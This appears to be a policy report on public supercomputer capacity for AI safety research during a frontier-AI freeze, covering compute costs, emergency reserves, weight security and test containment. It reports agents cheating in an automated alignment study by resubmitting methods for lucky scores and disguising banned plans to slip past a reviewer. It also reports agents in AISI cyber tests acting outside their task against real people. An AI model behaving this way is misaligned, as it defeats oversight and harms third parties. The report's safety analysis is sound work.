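Large models need many chips even for short experiments. Fully retraining a 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 830 chips, so Isambard-AI could run only six such experiments at a time, compared with more than 5,000 on small models.

Longer training is also feasible. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1, which reasons step by step before answering, took about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Researchers would need a similar run to test whether a safety fix survives more reinforcement learning. One such run would fit easily within the largest Open Access award on Isambard-AI. For a model that uses five times as many parameters per token, as the 5-trillion-parameter example does, the same training would occupy the whole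 machine for nearly six days.

### Whether small-model results carry over

The strongest evidence that research using little compute can improve frontier models comes from an experiment Chen and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The model trained with the best solution, which used only 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

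Chen and colleagues also tested the methods from the small-model experiments on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. Agents then worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week each, and again succeeded. Even the 72-billion-parameter model is small, at about one-seventieth the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model.

The Opus experiment covers much more of that distance, but it does not show that an agent can align a frontier model from scratch, because the early version had already received some alignment-related training. The audit measured only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so the 65% figure does not cover any others. A government would also struggle to repeat the experiment on its own machine, because even developers that publish a finished model's weights rarely publish versions from partway through its alignment training.

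Other failures may not show up on benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking them notice. Developers would then go ahead with false confidence. More chips would not solve this, and could make it worse if agents produced research faster than people could check it.

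More chips could help researchers study rare failures. Chen and colleagues' experiments need little compute because the small models fail often, in short conversations. They point out that harder failures might appear only after an agent has been working for days, and that researchers might need many long runs to observe one reliably.

In the earlier example, testers need about 300 runs to catch a model that sabotages its work in 1% of runs. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, which would buy about 67 chip-hours at $2.50 per chip-hour, the 300 runs would take 20,000 chip-hours. The agents in the August study scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. Testing that many methods for this failure would take about 3 million chip-hours, or 23 days on all of Isambard-AI. The compute needed could be several times higher, because 300 runs per method are too few to tell whether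 a fix works or just got lucky.

### Teams of AI agents

If AI agents do much of the research, running the agents can take far more compute than their experiments. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour in API charges, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At 85 cents per million tokens, the rate AISI found for two earlier Opus models, $4 buys about 4.7 million tokens. A thousand agents running around the clock would therefore use about 113 billion tokens a day.

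That is almost exactly what Isambard-AI could process each day with the 5-trillion-parameter model at 5% of the machine's peak. Each agent would need about five chips to run its model, but only about a third of a chip on average to train the small models in its experiments. At 1% of peak, the machine could support only about 200 agents. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 needs about half as much arithmetic per token, so the machine could run roughly twice as many agents, though their model would be several months behind the best closed ones.

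Some of these agents would have to monitor the others. In the August study, separate copies of Claude checked the code before each experiment and later searched the agents' transcripts for cheating. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

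The study ran its agents through an API. During a freeze that still let companies serve customers, a research team could do the same and run its experiments on a modest public machine. If a freeze or an export order cut off the API, the team would have to run an open-weight model itself and could need more than ten times as many public chips.

### Retraining a frontier model

Researchers might discover that the way developers train models makes them dangerous, and that fine-tuning cannot repair the damage. They would then have to train a model again from the beginning by a safer method. Isambard-AI, used whole for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, would supply

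5,448 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The 40% is also optimistic. The total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ at the speed of the main *Apertus* run, and about 0.9 × 10²⁵ with that team's allowance for overheads.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute a frontier training run takes in late 2026. The largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If that growth continued, the largest runs now take about 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 200 times what Isambard-AI could do in 90 days.

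Even the planned Solstice machine would need 13 to 17 months for one such run, and a safer method would probably not work the first time. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs.

A model below the frontier can still be useful for testing a safer method. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, and training takes about six operations per parameter, so 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train a similar model on 27 trillion tokens, or 14 trillion with the *Apertus* team's overheads. Developers of leading open-weight models in 2024 and 2025 reported using about 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Isambard-AI might therefore complete one training run for a large modern model in a 90-day freeze, if nobody else used the machine and nothing serious went wrong. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid such a run unless an exception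 were made.

### What a developer's safety share would provide

Anthropic may already use more compute for safety than any public machine in operation could supply. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e in December 2025, so these shares give about 43,000 H100e for safety. The true number was probably higher, because the company had more compute by July.

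The 6% figure is based on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

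The table compares public machines with this estimate and with the AI Futures Project's 5% and 25% floors. The December 2026 rows assume that OpenAI's compute grew fourfold this year, which Epoch AI thought likely in May.

| Source of compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 |
| Lux, including AMD's share | 25,000 |
| Anthropic's safety work, rough estimate | 43,000 |
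| 5% of OpenAI's compute, December 2025 | 87,000 |
| Solstice, planned | 230,000 |
| 5% of OpenAI's compute, December 2026 | 350,000 |
| 25% of OpenAI's compute, December 2025 | 435,000 |
| 25% of OpenAI's compute, December 2026 | 1.7 million |

Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Lux together have about 54,000 H100e, less than two-thirds of the 87,000 that would equal 5% of OpenAI's compute a year ago. The difference hardly matters for experiments on small models, because researchers would run out of good ideas or staff long before they used that much compute. For retraining, the amount of compute matters a great deal. At 40% of peak throughput, OpenAI could repeat a frontier training run in 50 to 67 days with 1.7 million H100e, but would need 8 to 11 months with 350,000.

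### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A developer can also promise compute for safety and fail to deliver it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

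The pledged compute would also have become a small share of OpenAI's total, even if the company had kept its promise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. If that was the compute "secured to date", 20% would be about 21,000 H100e, or 1.2% of OpenAI's compute two years later. The pledge would be larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not received. A minimum set as a share of current compute would grow with the company. It would also need someone outside the company to check it, which the 2023 pledge did not have.

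### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan's model estimates how much devoting a larger share of compute to safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the baseline, a developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%.

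In the model, more capable AI is more dangerous, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. The amount of knowledge gained each month depends on the safety share, *s*:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying models the developer already runs. Dedicated compute speeds up the other half, with diminishing returns, so raising the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by about a fifth.

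Gan then considers a case where customers give up compute for safety while capability research keeps its 50%. He limits their loss to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the safety share stays constant, that limit allows it to rise to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if the developer puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and gradually returns to 5%. Starting high helps because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come, and because customers lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

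The compute could come from capability research instead of customers. This would delay better models, but it would also give safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous models arrived. In the main version of Gan's model, taking compute from customers costs less, but taking it from research costs less if research uses more than 64% of the developer's compute. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Based on that figure, Gan would slow capability research instead, although the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

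### Why the fall from 75% to 51% is not a measurement

Gan assumed a value for the productivity of safety research in the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be. The group also guessed that a system of risk limits could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would have that effect.

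With that setting, 18 months of safety research at the normal 5% share removes nearly four-fifths of the danger that the final model would otherwise pose. Someone who doubts that today's methods work on much more capable models would start with a far lower figure. Gan also assumed the starting shares, the square root in the learning formula, and how the danger is spread over the 18 months.

Some changes to these assumptions make little difference. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Other changes nearly eliminate the benefit. With a constant safety share, Gan found a 98% probability of catastrophe when safety research was weak, became less useful as models improved, and also sped up capabilities. The probability was 99% when danger continued after the 18 months instead of ending there.

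The model is even less informative about public compute because, in it, learning depends on the share of one developer's compute that goes to safety, not on the number of chips. It does not include outside researchers or a freeze. It also assumes that safety teams can use the developer's newest models, which researchers on a public machine often cannot access.

Under the learning formula, the benefit of a public machine would depend heavily on the circumstances. Isambard-AI equals about 0.3% of OpenAI's compute in December 2025. Added to a 5% safety share, it would speed up learning by only 1.5%. But if a freeze had taken away all of OpenAI's safety compute, Isambard-AI would restore a quarter of the learning that depends on compute, because the formula uses the square root of compute, so the first few chips add the most. No one has tested whether real safety research follows that curve,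 and the calculation assumes that the public machine would have OpenAI's models and staff.

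## Making a public supercomputer ready for an emergency

A public supercomputer's readiness is the time between a government's order and the first useful work, such as a test result officials can act on. In a 90-day freeze, each week of preparation uses about 8% of the time for research.

Teams can prepare several things at once, so the slowest step largely determines the total time. If building a safe test environment takes nine weeks and clearing the machine takes two days, clearing it in an hour instead would barely shorten the total. There is no public record of anyone timing the whole sequence for AI safety work, but some steps have partial precedents.

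| Step | Closest public precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear other users' jobs | COVID-19 research in 2020, which shared machines with other work | No figure for a whole machine |
| Obtain a closed model's weights | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Los Alamos National Laboratory | No public figure |
| Protect the weights | None at the highest levels of security | Unknown |
| Adapt software to the chips | The same Los Alamos agreement | No public figure |
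| Bring in cleared staff | None for AI testing | Unknown |
| Contain the models under test | AISI's new controls after an incident in July 2026 | About nine weeks |
| Start runs | COVID-19 research in 2020 | Nine days from the first approach to the White House |

### The COVID-19 precedent

IBM took a plan for pooling supercomputers to the White House on 17 March 2020, and the first research project started on 26 March. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how IBM, two federal agencies and the White House science office set up the scheme between those dates. Its website opened on 23 March, and the first proposal arrived the next day. Once a project was matched to a machine, its researchers typically got access in a day or two. The organisers had expected this stage to take much longer because it was the only one that required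 a signed agreement.

The consortium was quick partly because it borrowed an NSF system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. PRACE, a European network that shared supercomputers among countries, normally took five months to answer a proposal, but reviewers for its COVID-19 call finished in a few days.

The members of the American consortium agreed to a short statement that each would take part at its own risk and without liability to the others, and they signed no formal contracts with one another. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint based on the consortium's experience, explains that this arrangement limited the work to open, publishable research. An AI developer is very unlikely to hand over its most valuable model on such terms. Nine days is therefore a reasonable guide for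 tests of open-weight models, but probably far too optimistic for closed ones.

The blueprint proposed a permanent reserve, modelled partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit planes to the military for use in a crisis. A programme office would negotiate agreements in advance, define what starts and ends an emergency, and hold at least one exercise a year. The office would cost about $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million, not including extra computers.

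Five years later, the reserve still seems to be only a pilot office. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a report on a tabletop exercise from December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. The pilot's members include the Defense and Energy Departments, NSF and the National Institutes of Health, but not the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

Some current US officials have done this before. Darío Gil, who now leads the Genesis Mission, came up with the idea for the consortium when he was head of research at IBM. He approached Michael Kratsios, then a government official and now the White House science director.

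### Clearing other users off

Many supercomputers limit each job to a day or two so that the queue keeps moving. If the operator of such a machine starts no new jobs, chips will become free within that time without anyone losing work. Suspending jobs that save their progress, as Isambard-AI's designers planned, would be faster, but the government would need the right to order it.

The main objection to taking over a shared machine is the harm to other science. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledges that the COVID-19 effort delayed other research and added to the workload of the staff who ran it. Using all of Isambard-AI for 90 days would take 11.8 million chip-hours from other users, worth roughly £13 million at a little over £1 each. Some users could lose more than the value of their hours, such as a doctoral student whose funding runs out before the machine is available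 again.

But most emergency work would not need the whole machine. One copy of the 5-trillion-parameter example model takes 104 chips, or 2% of Isambard-AI, and experiments on small models need even fewer. The government could take chips in stages and give displaced projects extra time afterwards. Only large teams of AI agents or a long training run would justify stopping everyone else's work.

### Getting the weights and protecting them

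The example model's 5 terabytes of weights would take a little over an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection, or a courier could carry them on a few drives. Negotiating the terms of the transfer would probably take much longer. The developer would want to know who could reach the weights, whether the government could alter them, who would pay if they leaked, and when the government would delete its copy.

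The closest precedent is OpenAI's January 2025 announcement that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, an Nvidia supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. This shows that a developer will sometimes let a closed model run on a government machine. But those scientists wanted to use the model in their research. A company might be less willing to help a government look for faults in its model, especially if the results could delay a release.

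Protection could take even longer to arrange. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop even their top-priority operations. IFP reports that no commercial AI data centre is close to level 5. A university supercomputer with hundreds of outside users presumably isn't either.

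IFP therefore wants the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND to build a prototype cluster at security level 4 or 5. In an emergency, companies could move their most sensitive weights there. The agencies could start with a small inference facility, using chips donated by developers, chip makers or cloud companies. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. RAND is highly confident that such a facility could protect weights for five years, and says it could be built with existing chips and without research breakthroughs.

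Even the cheaper version could be useful, because researchers could test a closed model in private on a few racks. IFP puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at over $3 million. An Nvidia 72-chip rack has more than 13 terabytes of fast memory, so it could hold the 5-trillion-parameter model and its working memory. The facility would be too small to run a thousand AI agents. Because RAND designed it for inference, engineers might also have to change it before researchers could retrain a large model on it.

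IFP also proposes a verifiable data centre, where outsiders could check what the chips were doing without seeing the owner's secrets. Inspectors might measure the site's power use, since training and inference draw power in different patterns. They might also rerun a small sample of its jobs to see whether the results matched. None of these methods is mature. IFP wants the intelligence agencies to look for ways to cheat these checks, and expects a complete design to take several pilot projects.

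In an international freeze, a government could use a verifiable public supercomputer to show other countries that it was testing existing models and not training a new one. But IFP recommends keeping the verifiable data centre separate from the secure cluster, because some verification equipment would give both spies and the models inside more ways to attack the system. A government with only one facility would have to choose between letting foreign inspectors verify more and protecting closed weights better.

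### Software and staff

The ordinary processors in Isambard-AI's superchips are Arm designs, so engineers have to rebuild programs written for the more common x86 processors. Popular open-source tools already run open-weight models on Nvidia and AMD chips. Closed models are harder to set up because developers run them with private software, some of it written for Google's or Amazon's chips. Venado uses the same superchips as Isambard-AI, so OpenAI has presumably adapted at least one of its models to them. Other developers might need days or months to adapt theirs, and there is no public estimate.

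A government can do much of this in advance. NSF's slide deck *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* lists as one lesson that projects went faster when data, data-sharing agreements and code were already in place. AISI could keep its main tests and a large open-weight model installed on Isambard-AI, and rerun the tests after each software update. Its staff would then find most problems before an emergency, although they would still need the developer's help with a closed model.

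Staff may take longer to arrange than software. COVID-19 researchers did not need security clearance for work they were going to publish, but people handling secret tests or closed weights probably would. Vetting for the most sensitive work can take months. The National Science and Technology Council compares its proposed reserve to the US Merchant Marine, which keeps civilian sailors ready for wartime. The AI equivalent would be a list of researchers who had already passed government vetting and practised on the machine. Safety researchers from AI companies would be obvious candidates because they know the models, but they should not have the final say on their own employer's model.

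Some critics doubt that governments can run AI systems as well as companies do. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls the workforce "the biggest hurdle". He argues that higher pay alone can't solve the problem, because the best specialists also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports them. He was responding to a 2024 proposal for the US government to build its own chips, data centres and applications, a far larger undertaking than an emergency reserve.

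Lockwood's own examples weaken the objection to a reserve. He points out that the Energy Department and NSF have provided national supercomputers for decades by working with contractors and industry. A company called UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge, for instance. The newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly argues that the federal government already has the experience to run large machines, while most American states do not. The evidence therefore favours paying an experienced laboratory or university to operate the reserve instead of creating a new department. Such operators are used to serving scientists, though, and might need extra staff to handle a secret emergency at night.

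### Containing the models under test

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its security incident in July 2026, although its computers were working normally. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had acted outside their task and against real people and organisations, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July.

Most testing resumed about nine weeks later. AISI first had to tighten its controls on internet access, begin monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsider the design of the tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. Several of its teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI described it as only the first phase.

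If a similar nine-week delay began on the first day of a 90-day freeze, researchers would have less than four weeks left for the riskiest tests. Building a safe environment from nothing could take more or less time, since AISI already had a test system but also had an incident to investigate. But a team setting up on an unfamiliar supercomputer might easily need nine weeks.

On a shared research machine, operators would have to separate a block of chips, along with its network and storage, from everything else. They would also need to give the agents the tools for a realistic test without connecting them to the open internet.

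*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, suggests that operators give agents as few permissions as possible, use short-lived passwords and keys that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards, which testers often switch off.

Containment also affects when the first runs can start. A cautious team would begin with a short test on an open-weight model, check that the monitoring catches a deliberate violation, and only then load the closed model. The test might add a few days, but a failure at this stage would delay the work far less than another nine-week pause.

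### A dedicated reserve, a right to interrupt, or a cloud contract

A government could keep some chips solely for emergencies, reserve the right to interrupt other work on a shared machine, or pay a cloud company to supply chips on demand. The table compares these options for 1,000 H100-class chips. It assumes that a chip-hour costs about £1.10 on a public machine, based on Isambard-AI's expected costs, and £2 on rented chips, as assumed earlier.

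| | Dedicated reserve | Right to interrupt | Standby cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in a normal year | About £10 million | Little beyond exercises | A retainer; no public price |
| Cost of 90 days' use | Nothing extra | £2.4 million of other users' time | £4.3 million in rent |
| Time to free the chips | Hours | Hours, or a day or two if jobs finish | Whatever the contract guarantees |
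| Ageing of hardware | The government has to replace old chips | The host replaces them with the rest of the machine | The contract can require newer chips |

The dedicated reserve is the quickest option because its software, staff and security can all be in place beforehand. It is also the option most open to the objection that idle chips waste money. If an emergency came once in ten years, the standby chips would cost about £100 million per emergency. With world computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, a reserve that stayed the same size would also see its share of that capacity fall to about 6% of its original level after three years.

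Hyperdimensional argues that renting costs significantly more than owning in the long run, but that depends on how much a government uses the chips. At the prices above, owning 1,000 chips is cheaper only if the government needs them for more than about 200 days a year. Chips left idle until an emergency would not reach that figure, but they easily could if AISI used them for its daily testing. The staff would then also know how to run frontier models on them before an emergency came.

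The National Science and Technology Council proposed something similar for shared machines. The government would pay for up to 20% more capacity than a laboratory needed. The laboratory would use the extra chips in normal times and, in return, give up a much larger part of its system in an emergency. On a machine like Isambard-AI, 20% would be about 1,090 chips, or £45 million at the average cost of the original chips. The arrangement would avoid idle hardware and compensate ordinary users for the risk of interruption.

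A right to interrupt is the cheapest option, but it could be useless if nobody has practised using it. A two-day exercise on all of Isambard-AI would take about 260,000 chip-hours, worth around £290,000. It would show how long operators need to clear the machine, isolate part of it and start a large model. An exercise on a few hundred chips would test nearly the same procedures for much less.

A cloud contract suits a government that wants new chips without owning a data centre. The retainer could approach the full rent of £17.5 million a year if the provider keeps the chips idle until an emergency. It could be much lower if the provider rents them to customers who accept interruption, though the chips would then take longer to free. The contract would also have to specify whether the government could isolate the chips and keep the provider's staff away from the model weights.

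The type of emergency could change which option works. If a freeze stopped frontier training, cloud companies might have many spare chips, and a government could rent them without having paid a retainer. If a cyberattack had compromised the cloud companies, or a treaty required them to shut down, a retainer contract might provide nothing. In a response quoted in the National Science and Technology Council blueprint, the computer maker HPE warned that a crisis could disrupt the computers in the reserve. This is a good reason not to keep the only copy of the test software with one provider.

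Most governments would probably do best with a small secure cluster that evaluators use every day and the right to interrupt other work on a larger public machine. Evaluators could start testing a closed model on the secure cluster while operators cleared the shared machine for experiments on open-weight models. A cloud contract could add chips for less sensitive work. The small cluster would cost much more per chip than the shared machine, but its main purpose would be to avoid delays in arranging for model weights, staff and containment.

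### Could a reserve become a state frontier project?

A government with a large stock of chips might be tempted to train its own frontier model. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. A reserve built for safety work could make such a programme easier to start, particularly during a freeze that had stopped every private competitor.

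The danger depends partly on the reserve's size. A thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak would supply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a frontier training run in late 2026. Hundreds of thousands of chips could supply a substantial fraction of such a run in the same time.

A government that held a frontier model's weights could fine-tune the model for surveillance or cyberattacks with very little compute, without having to train its own. Limiting the number of chips would not prevent this, so the agreement for each model should restrict what the government can use it for and require officials to delete the weights afterwards.

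*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests safeguards for a state AGI project without arguing for or against creating one. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and staff could trigger an emergency pause. A compute reserve could adopt simpler versions of these rules from the start. Its founding law could forbid training runs above a fixed number of FLOP unless a board of experts approved them, and an outside auditor could check the supercomputer's job records against that limit.
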